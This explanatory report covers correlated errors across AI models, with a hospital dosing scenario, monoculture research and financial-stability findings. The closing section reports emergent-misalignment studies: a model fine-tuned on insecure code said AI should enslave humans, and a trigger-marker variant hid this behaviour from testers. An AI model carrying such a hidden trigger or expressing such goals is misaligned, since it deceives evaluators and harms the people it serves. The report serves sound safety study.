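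In other tests, voting has been less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a 15-model majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared.

### How often every check fails at once

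The effective number describes an average. A hospital with several checkers also needs to know how often all of them miss the same error. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to answer this kind of question about equipment such as backup pumps. The model divides each component's failures into those with a cause of their own and those with a common cause that disables every component at once, such as a flood or a design flaw. The beta factor, β, is the fraction with a common cause.

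Suppose three checkers each miss 5% of wrong prescriptions. If they fail independently, the probability that all three miss a given wrong prescription is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose 30% of each checker's misses have a common cause that makes all three miss together. The probability of such a miss is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, or about 1 in 67. The remaining misses are independent, and the chance that they coincide adds only about 0.00004 (0.035 × 0.035 × 0.035).

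All three checks therefore fail together about 120 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A fourth checker of the same kind would lower the failure rate calculated by assuming independence to 1 in 160,000, but the realistic rate would stay at about 1 in 67. The 30% is an assumption here, and an assessor would have to measure it for the actual checkers.

Correlations between pairs of checkers are not enough to determine how often all the checkers miss the same error. Suppose that three checkers review 1,000 wrong prescriptions, that each misses 50, and that each pair has 15 misses in common. If every pair has the same 15 in common, all three checkers miss those 15. If the three sets of 15 don't overlap, the third checker always catches the errors that the other two both miss. The error rates and pairwise correlations are identical in both cases.

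*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point for any group of three or more models and shows that it matters in practice. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on about 2.1%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, no router or voting scheme that picks one of the models' answers can solve a problem that every model gets wrong.

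### A precedent from the 1980s

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write separate programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where spare parts had been used successfully. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study, points out that parts that wear out physically can fail independently, but this does not mean that design mistakes in software will.

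In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They then ran every program on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

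Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the failures came from identical misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line with the middle point on either side of the chosen starting point. The common failures involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom could not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested instead that some parts of a problem are simply harder, and that different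 people get them wrong in the same way.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students working without a strict development process, that the programs were small, and that 200 acceptance tests for each program were too few. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which the critics had published failure rates. They added that nobody had shown that a stricter process reduces the failures that programs have in common. The NASA study, which used 20 programs from four universities, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

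The reply also contains evidence in favour of using several programs. A single program failed on about 700 cases per million on average, while groups of three failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one. Knight and Leveson concluded that people should not calculate the method's reliability as if failures were independent, not that they should never use it.

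Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that cost was a major obstacle to writing several versions of a program, and that cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with the idea again. But if one AI model writes all the versions, they may share even more faults than the students' programs did.

### Whether tests exaggerate the problem

Some of the measured correlation may come from the tests themselves. The simplest cause is an error in the answer key, because every model that gives the right answer is then marked wrong, and they all appear to make the same mistake.

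A few errors in a test's answer key can make models' mistakes look correlated when they are independent. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and that two models make genuine, independent errors on 3% of questions. The test would mark each model wrong on about 49 questions, and both wrong on about 20. Their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.37, although the true correlation is zero. If the models made genuine errors on 20% of questions instead, the same faulty key would produce a correlation of only 0.04.

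Errors in the answer keys might therefore explain part of the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues' use of two leaderboards doesn't fully protect against this, since both draw questions from the same collection, MMLU. Flawed questions might also explain a small result in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), where all four models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, got six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. Grading software can also introduce errors. Chen had to re-mark all his results after discovering that an earlier program had misread the answers of wordy models.

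Difficulty is another possible cause. If some questions are much harder than others, even models with nothing in common will tend to fail on the same ones. Kohli tested this explanation by using disagreement among 100 people on each question as a sign of difficulty. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy of independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer scale. On the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent judges. But questions that are easy for people may be hard for models, so these results do not rule out difficulty as a cause.

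An assessor choosing a remedy for a shared error needs to know its cause. If the answer key is wrong, only the key needs fixing. If the case is hard for everyone, a pharmacist may miss the error too, so the hospital can't count on human review to catch it. If the error is peculiar to AI models, a pharmacist is more likely to notice it.

Multiple-choice tests can also make shared failure look rarer than it is, because when many models take the test, at least one will often guess correctly. Chen gave a group of models 79 science questions in two forms. When the models could choose from a list of options, every question was answered correctly by at least one of them. When they had to write their own answers, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. A prescribing tool often has to produce a dose without a list of options, so a multiple-choice test could badly underestimate how often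 all such tools fail on the same case.

For these reasons, an assessor should not use a correlation from a public leaderboard in a calculation about hospitals. The leaderboards are strong evidence that independence is a poor default assumption, but they don't show how correlated models' errors would be in a hospital.

### What an assessor should run

In the hospital case, the assessor should run all five complete tools on patient records that match the normal mix of patients, plus extra records from high-risk groups such as people with weak kidneys. The assessor should report results for the high-risk groups separately, because the extra difficult cases change both the error rates and the correlation.

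A model can give different answers to the same question, so the assessor should run each record through the model several times. Tieman and Markou, for example, ran every test question five times. Repeated runs show which errors are occasional and which happen every time. They also show how often a tool repeats its own mistakes, a useful benchmark for how often different tools make the same mistakes.

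The assessor needs to record each recommended dose, as well as whether it was right. Specialists should then review every case that two or more tools got wrong, without seeing the tools' answers, and correct the answer key where necessary. They should also note how serious each error is. Kim and colleagues point out that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, but a dose 5% too high is very different from one that could kill.

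The final report should give the joint error rate for each pair of tools, how often the tools recommended the same wrong dose, and how often all five failed. Each figure needs an uncertainty range. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. If pharmacists approve the prescriptions, they should review the same cases so the assessor can measure how often the tools and the pharmacists fail on the same case.

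Gorbett and colleagues partly solve the problem of measuring shared errors when nobody knows the right answers, for example when a hospital is monitoring a tool in daily use. They show two models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, both must have made a mistake. The models' rate of shared error is at least as high as the rate at which this happens.

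The method misses models that are consistently wrong, such as two tools that both accept the false statement and reject the true one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the method caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the test. A low result is therefore weak evidence of safety. The prescribing tools in the hospital case might well indicate consistently that a patient needs the standard dose.

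### Whether mixing vendors helps

Buying tools from different vendors does not diversify the underlying model if all the vendors use the same one, as in the hospital case. Choosing models from different developers helps a little, but probably less than most buyers expect. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most similar pairs all came from different developers, including Claude with Gemini and GPT-4o with Claude.

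Gorbett and colleagues found a clearer difference in correlation, but it had little effect on how often models made the same mistake. They studied 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to detect whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation also fell, but this share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

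By the formula for joint error, a more diverse pair of tools can fail together more often if one of them is less accurate. Suppose a hospital has two tools that each have an error rate of 5%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Both are wrong on the same case about 2.2% of the time. The hospital then replaces one with a tool from another developer that has an error rate of 10%, and the correlation falls to 0.3. Both are now wrong on the same case about 2.5% of the time.

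Using different models helps more when they are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from one strong model with one answer from each of three different models of similar quality. The mixed group was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. When he combined models without matching their quality, the majority vote usually did worse than the best model in the group.

Choosing models by how differently they behave, rather than by who made them, also helps. Tieman and Markou collected replies from 38 models to the same open-ended prompts and compressed the replies in pairs to measure their similarity, since replies with similar patterns compress into less space. They then picked groups of five models whose replies had little in common. Under a majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

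A gap in the training data can limit even a careful selection of models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses mathematically what happens when several models learn from one dataset. Retraining from a different random starting point can help when an error comes from randomness in training. But if the dataset lacks the relevant cases, every model may fail in the same way, and in general only more independent data will help.

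If one patient in 1,000 has a certain condition, a random set of 1,000 patient records has a 37% chance of including no one with it. With 3,000 records, the chance falls to 5%. Ten models trained on the same set, with no such patients in it, would have no more information about them than one model would.

A hospital may therefore gain more from a check that works differently. Ordinary software could calculate the maximum dose from the patient's kidney function using a fixed medical formula, and it would not inherit a mistake from a language model's training data. It could still fail together with the AI tool if both relied on the same incorrect blood test, so the assessor should also include some records with wrong test results.

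## Estimating how shared mistakes become large-scale harm

Knowing how often AI tools make the same mistake is not enough to predict how much harm the mistake will do. If every film-recommendation service suggests the same bad film, millions of people waste an evening. A shared error in prescriptions can kill people even if it affects far fewer of them. Four questions help an assessor estimate the scale of the harm:

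1. **Reach:** How many important decisions depend on the model?
2. **Timing:** Do the errors happen all at once or over several months?
3. **Recovery:** Can people notice the errors and reverse them before they do lasting harm?
4. **Knock-on effects:** Does the first failure cause others?

### The checklist applied to the hospital case

In the hospital scenario, 10,000 wrong recommendations led to 200 deaths. The invented numbers below show how those totals could arise and how they depend on the four answers.

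The first step is to estimate the mistake's reach. Suppose that each week, each of the 40 hospitals gives the blood thinner to 32 patients with weak kidneys, and that the updated model gets the dose wrong for 30% of them. That makes 40 × 32 × 0.3 = 384 wrong recommendations a week, or about 10,000 in 26 weeks. If staff catch 80% of them and one in ten of the remaining 2,000 patients dies, there would be 200 deaths. If the same model served 400 such hospitals, there would be 2,000.

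The number of deaths also depends on timing. Spread over 26 weeks, 2,000 overdoses amount to about two a week at each hospital, which its doctors can treat. Suppose instead that the tools recalculate every current patient's dose in a single weekend, giving each hospital 50 overdoses at once. If a hospital can properly treat only ten of them, and one of those ten patients dies along with a quarter of the other 40, it has 11 deaths. The 40 hospitals together then have 440 deaths, more than twice as many as when the same number of overdoses is spread over 26 weeks. However, staff would notice 50 overdoses in a weekend much sooner than two a week.

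Recovery depends mostly on how quickly somebody finds the fault. If the hospitals found it after two weeks instead of 26, there would be 768 wrong recommendations, about 154 overdoses and about 15 deaths. Staff would have to restore the old model and also find every patient whose record still contained the wrong dose.

Switching off the tools could itself cause delays. If a pharmacist checks 300 prescriptions a day with the tool and 200 without it, a third of each day's prescriptions have to wait. A hospital might send patients to its neighbour during a local breakdown, but here the neighbour has switched off its tool too.

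Because these quantities multiply, small uncertainties combine into a large one. If the assessor's estimates of the weekly errors, the share that staff miss and the weeks until discovery could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the number of deaths could be anywhere from 25 to 1,600. A single figure of 200 would not show that this range extends to both sides of California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

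### The CrowdStrike outage

A software failure on July 19, 2024 shows how these four factors work. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. AI played no part in the fault. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. That count badly understates the failure's reach, because many of the machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

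CrowdStrike's update needed 21 pieces of data, but the software already on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier updates had never used the 21st, so neither the company's tests nor months of ordinary operation had revealed the mismatch.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Recovery took far longer because many crashed computers could not download the correction, and staff had to repair them one at a time. About ten days later, the company reported that roughly 99% of its Windows installations were running again. Delta Air Lines lost track of its crews when its scheduling system could not keep up, and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

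A faulty AI model would probably be easier to repair if it ran on the developer's own servers, since the developer could restore the old version for everyone at once. But its errors could be much harder to detect than a computer crash, which people notice within minutes. A wrong but plausible drug dose, for example, may go unnoticed for months.

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing this kind of update in stages. In the hospital case, a four-week trial at two hospitals would limit the damage to about 77 wrong recommendations, 15 overdoses and one or two deaths. But one or two deaths might not alert anyone to the problem, so a trial helps only if somebody compares the new model's doses with the correct ones before the wider release.

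### Why a better shared tool can leave its users worse off

Organisations often have good reasons to choose the same model as everyone else. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can still leave them all worse off, even without a sudden fault. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can have its own staff rank the applicants or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than the staff. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant still available.

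In a simplified example with invented numbers, one applicant is outstanding and the others are ordinary. Each firm's staff rank her first 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's staff, and the algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time. In all other rankings, she is near the bottom. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
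|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring her, compared with 42% if both had relied on their staff. The chance is lower because both firms miss her whenever the algorithm overlooks her, which is 20% of the time, while two independent groups of staff would both overlook her only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

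Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of staff accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm ranks applicants less accurately. Both conditions always hold in one standard model of ranking errors. In another model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in a third, it can help when there are 15 applicants.

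The losses in their examples are mostly small. In one, the people hired were worth about 4% less to the firms than if both firms had used their own staff. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. They also constructed cases in which the loss was large enough to turn a positive total negative. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there did not seem to pose a grave risk. It left open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture.

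The result does not carry over directly to hospitals, because they don't compete for correct doses the way firms compete for applicants. A more accurate shared tool should reduce the average number of dosing errors, but it can increase the chance of a disaster. Suppose that 40 hospitals can either share one tool, with a 1% chance each year of a serious fault that affects them all, or use 40 separate tools, each with an independent 2% chance. The shared tool causes faults at fewer hospitals on average, 0.4 a year compared with 0.8, but it has a 1 in 100 chance each year of failing at all 40. With separate tools, the chance that even six hospitals have faults in the same year is only about 1 in 7,000.

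### People rejected by every decision-maker

Shared errors can also do serious harm to individuals without causing a sudden crisis. A person whom one bank wrongly refuses a loan can try another, but that may not help if all the banks use similar software. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a "systemic failure" when every decision-maker fails the same person. They measure the problem with a ratio:

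Homogenization = observed rate of systemic failure / rate expected if failures were independent

For example, suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of reliable borrowers. If their errors were independent, 0.1% of these borrowers would be rejected by all three. If the actual share is 2%, the ratio of actual to expected is 20. An assessor should report the 2% as well as the ratio, because an extremely rare event can also have a ratio of 20.

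The researchers tested whether shared training data increases this ratio. They trained groups of simple models to predict things such as credit risk, employment and health insurance. In some groups, all the models learned from the same records, while in others each model learned from separate records drawn from the same source. The groups that shared records generally failed the same people more often, although the average error rates were almost identical. There were exceptions, partly because so few people are failed by every model that small changes can alter the count considerably.

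The ratios were also higher for individuals than for racial groups. A fairness check that compares only group averages could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

Sharing a large pre-trained model had less predictable effects. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models built on a shared base called CLIP. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's much broader training may have kept the CLIP-based models from learning the quirks of one small dataset. The CLIP-based models also had more failures in common when the researchers left the base unchanged and trained only a small final layer than when they retrained the whole model.

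These models were small by current standards, and the results do not show how prescribing tools would behave. Based on these results, a list of products with the same underlying model is useful for deciding where to look for shared failures, but it cannot replace testing the finished products.

### When AI systems react to one another

In a market, one trader's mistake changes the price that every other trader sees, so shared errors can compound. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, using language models that traded a simulated asset.

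Researchers first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five responses to each scenario. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap could explain and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar residuals. Capability was measured by scores on two general tests: MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two replies. Average capability and a shared developer together accounted for 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs using MMLU-Pro scores and 48% using Chatbot Arena scores. Sharing a developer had no statistically significant effect of its own.

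This correlation limits how much averaging over more models can cancel out their individual differences. The leftover trading of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010, about half as much, however many models were included. By the formula for correlated errors, the average of 100 models would have a variance of about 0.0101, compared with about 0.0002 if the models were independent.

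The researchers then built a market with one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. Each simulation used only one of three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. As the models replaced more of the noise traders, prices stayed closer to the true value. This also happened when the models read neutral market commentary, and in those simulations every order they placed moved the price in the right direction.

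False commentary reversed the result. In every round, all the models read eight comments saying that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When the true value jumped to 120 and the price was still near 100, a model that believed the comments would put the value at 96 or less and sell when it should have bought. With only language models trading, the tracking error (the average distance between price and true value) reached five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini.

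The experiment shows that agreement among the models can stabilise a market when the information they share is true and destabilise it when that information is false. But the comparison with noise traders puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because noise traders ignore all information and so can't be misled. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether the models followed bad instructions. A comparison with human traders who read the same commentary would show whether AI makes the problem worse.

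The evidence that capability increases correlation is weaker than it looks. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they aren't 21 independent observations. The leftover trading also includes sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions. More capable models may therefore be more alike partly because they all read the scenarios correctly, while weaker models answer more randomly.

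The market simulations had only three or five runs per condition and left out much of what happens in real markets, such as trading in many related assets and traders adapting to each other. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that these features could strengthen or weaken the effect. By contrast, Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* reports that language models in the bank's simulations were less coordinated, but more unpredictable, than some trading systems that learned by trial and error. An assessor could reasonably use the five-to-sevenfold increase as a stress scenario, but not as a forecast.

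### What financial supervisors have found

Financial supervisors have paid close attention to shared AI models because they protect the financial system as well as individual banks. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice loans.

A year later, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee that firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system. Her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) added that the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly. The Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when AI traders might "herd" by all buying or selling together.

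By summer, Breeden was warning that trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and that new regulation might be necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England said that more capable agents and openly available models were making the financial system more interconnected through shared technologies and providers.

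Those connections can matter even when firms use AI for different purposes. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* describes European Central Bank research, also from November 2026, which found that institutions using the same technology for different tasks had common risks. For example, one provider's outage could stop fraud checks at one bank and loan decisions at another.

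Evidence of actual harm is still limited. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found little empirical evidence that correlated AI behaviour had affected markets. The board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on AI use, but only a few collected any on AI-related market correlations. Fewer than half gathered monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. With so little monitoring, the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance.

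### Who holds the data

To estimate the harm from a shared error, an assessor needs to know who depends on the model, what the model gets wrong and what happens to people as a result. Different organisations usually hold these pieces of information. The table shows how the information might be divided in the hospital case.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it probably can't see |
|---|---|---|
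| Model developer | Which vendors use the model, how much and in which version | Which hospitals rely on it, and what happens to patients |
| Software vendor | Its hospital customers and how its tool uses the model | Other vendors' tools and most patient outcomes |
| Hospital | Its prescriptions, staff corrections and deaths | Other hospitals' results, and perhaps the name of the model |

An assessor can combine this information in a dependence map, which lists the tools that support each service, such as prescribing. For each tool, the map records the vendor, the model and version, the cloud provider, the number of decisions, the human checks and the backup. In the hospital case, sorting these records by model would show that all five vendors depend on one model. It might also show that a hospital's backup tool runs on the same model as its main tool.

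Combining hospitals' outcome data would help people find a fault sooner. Suppose each hospital normally averages one death a month from bleeding among patients on this drug, and the faulty model adds an average of 0.83. Even without a fault, a hospital would have two or more such deaths in about 26% of months, so two deaths would not look unusual. Across 40 hospitals, the expected number would normally be 40 a month, with a standard deviation of about 6. The fault would raise the expected number to about 73, more than five standard deviations above normal. Someone with all 40 hospitals' figures could notice the problem within a month, while a hospital with only its own figures might miss it for half a year.

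Researchers can also measure dependence by studying outages. The Financial Stability Board cites work by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that interruptions to ChatGPT were associated with changes in trading volume and price volatility. Researchers could also study how hospital waiting times change when a model is unavailable. This would show how much hospitals rely on the model, but not how often it makes mistakes.

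### Proposals for closing the gap

The Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities keep registers of critical AI services and count how many institutions use each widely used model. Adding questions about this to reports that firms already file would be relatively cheap. But the answers may not be comparable, because when firms modify a purchased model, some describe it as a third party's and others as their own. Many AI providers are also outside financial regulators' authority, and firms object to the cost of extra reporting.

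A register would not show whether the tools make the same mistakes, so Ross and colleagues call for audits of whole populations of models. A regulator could run the same set of difficult cases through all the main prescribing tools without needing vendors' confidential customer data. The audit would find only the errors that its cases triggered, so the regulator would still need outcome data from hospitals.

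Britain has gone further by giving regulators powers over "critical third parties", outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The powers apply only once the Treasury designates a supplier, and by April 2026 it had designated none. Meg Hillier, who chairs the parliamentary committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A minister said the government expected to make its first decisions that year. The regime is aimed at failures and disruptions of a supplier's service, so it clearly covers an outage. It's less clear how well it would deal with a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers.

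The Bank of England is also researching "kill switches" for trading agents, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A switch could stop a spiral of selling, but if the agents also did much of the buying, stopping them all could leave sellers without buyers. Hospitals would face a similar problem if they switched off every prescribing tool at once, so they need to practise working without the tools first.

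Regulators could instead require organisations to use a wider variety of models. Ross and colleagues point out that individual buyers have little reason to do this voluntarily, because each one wants the most capable model. The main objection is that some buyers would have to use a less accurate tool and would make more mistakes in ordinary use. In the 40-hospital example, separate tools nearly eliminated the chance of a simultaneous failure but doubled the average number of faults. Requiring variety is easier to justify for backup tools, which hospitals use only when the main one fails.

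Dependence maps also create a security risk. An attacker could use a list of the hospitals that rely on each model to find where a single flaw would do the most damage. A regulator could keep the full map confidential and publish only totals, such as the share of prescriptions that depend on the most widely used model. Hospitals would then know that they shared a dependence, but outside researchers would find it harder to check the regulator's work.

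## Looking for dangerous abilities and behaviour nobody planned

An assessor can search for a dosing error because the hospital scenario describes one. That is much harder with an ability or a habit that nobody has thought of. Researchers call such surprises "emergent", but they use the word for three different things:

- A **sudden ability** is missing from smaller models and appears in larger ones.
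- An **accidental tendency** is a habit that a model picks up from training intended to teach it something else.
- An **interaction effect** arises only when AI agents affect one another, or when an agent gains tools and permissions.

### Whether abilities really appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some tasks, models across a wide range of sizes scored no better than random guessing, but even larger models did far better. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. If this pattern is real, tests on small models may not reveal what a large model will be able to do.

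In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps might be a "mirage" created by how researchers score the tests. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. When the three researchers switched to measures that reward partial progress, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves. They also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly just by choosing a suitable measure.

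Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get every step right, and its errors on different steps are independent. The model's chance of finishing the task is then its chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Reliability on each step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model must get all of them right. Raising its success rate on each step from 80% to 95% makes it more than five times as likely to finish. If the rate is 60%, a tester who runs the whole task 20 times has an 89% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model lacks the ability. In thetranscriptdesk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the OpenAI researcher gave reliability as one reason recent progress has felt sudden.

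A jump can also happen without any change to the model. Suppose the model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and new software lets it notice a failed step and retry it once. If the second attempt is independent of the first, each step now succeeds 96% of the time, and the chance of finishing a ten-step task rises from 11% to 66%.

One weakness of the mirage argument, according to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), is that some smooth measures can improve without the model getting better at the task. One such measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on every option scores 0.75, even though neither has learned anything about the questions.

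The paper instead compares models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It finds that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain level, even when performance is scored on a continuous scale. Another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also reports tasks where performance still jumps when the scoring method changes, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

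*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a third explanation, from research by Lu and colleagues. They attribute the supposed new abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and "in-context learning", or picking up a task from examples in the prompt. If they are right, a tester who leaves out the examples could miss an ability the model has.

The dispute matters less to an assessor than it might seem. A recipe for a nerve agent that fails at the ninth of ten steps doesn't produce the agent, so a jump in the completion rate is a real jump in danger even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. The mirage argument is still useful because it shows why testers should measure each step as well as the whole task. A rise in the success rate per step from 60% to 80% is easy to see long before the model can usually finish the task. But testers can measure this only for tasks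 whose steps they already know.

### How well anyone can forecast abilities

Broad averages are the easiest measures of AI progress to forecast. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* and other work, Epoch AI tracks progress with several measures, including an index that combines many tests into one score. On that index, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025 and GPT-5 scored 150.0 that August. A straight line through those two points gives 158.7 for early March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6.

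That success was partly luck. If the line starts from o3, released 16 days after the Gemini entry, it gives only 155.5. Even a good forecast of the index would not show which new abilities a model with that score will have.

Forecasts also fail when the trend changes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR used to estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. By early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

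If the best model's horizon is one hour and a developer expects a dangerous ability to appear at ten hours, the developer would have about 23 months to prepare at the old rate, but only 12 at the new one. Estimates from different years are not strictly comparable, though, because METR has changed its tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that it had little choice, since most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less.

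Progress has not sped up in this way for every ability. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, which mostly concern programming and mathematics. Developers can train models intensively in those subjects because computers can check the answers automatically. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had too little early data for a strong test. It is not safe to assume that other skills, such as laboratory biology, follow the programming trend.

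Individual models can also depart from the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many tests. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's later Risk Report of August 2026 put its Mythos models several months ahead of the company's trend line and its Opus models on it. A developer that scheduled its safety work by that line would have been months late for its most capable model.

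### Tendencies that training produces by accident

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that teaching a model one narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model a short extra round of training. The training set contained 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning.

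The researchers then asked the model open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the eight selected questions somewhat overstate the effect.

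Two control experiments helped to isolate the cause. When Betley and colleagues trained the model on secure code, the misaligned answers did not appear. The model also stayed aligned when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the examples showing an assistant harming a user who had not asked for flawed code, not just on the code being bad.

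In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present, and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. This version is more worrying for testers because someone who did not know about the marker would almost certainly have passed the model.

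OpenAI researchers later looked inside the models for an explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that the bad training strengthened an internal pattern linked to villainous characters in text. On this account, the model had already learned to imitate such characters during its original training, and the insecure code made it more likely to do so. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

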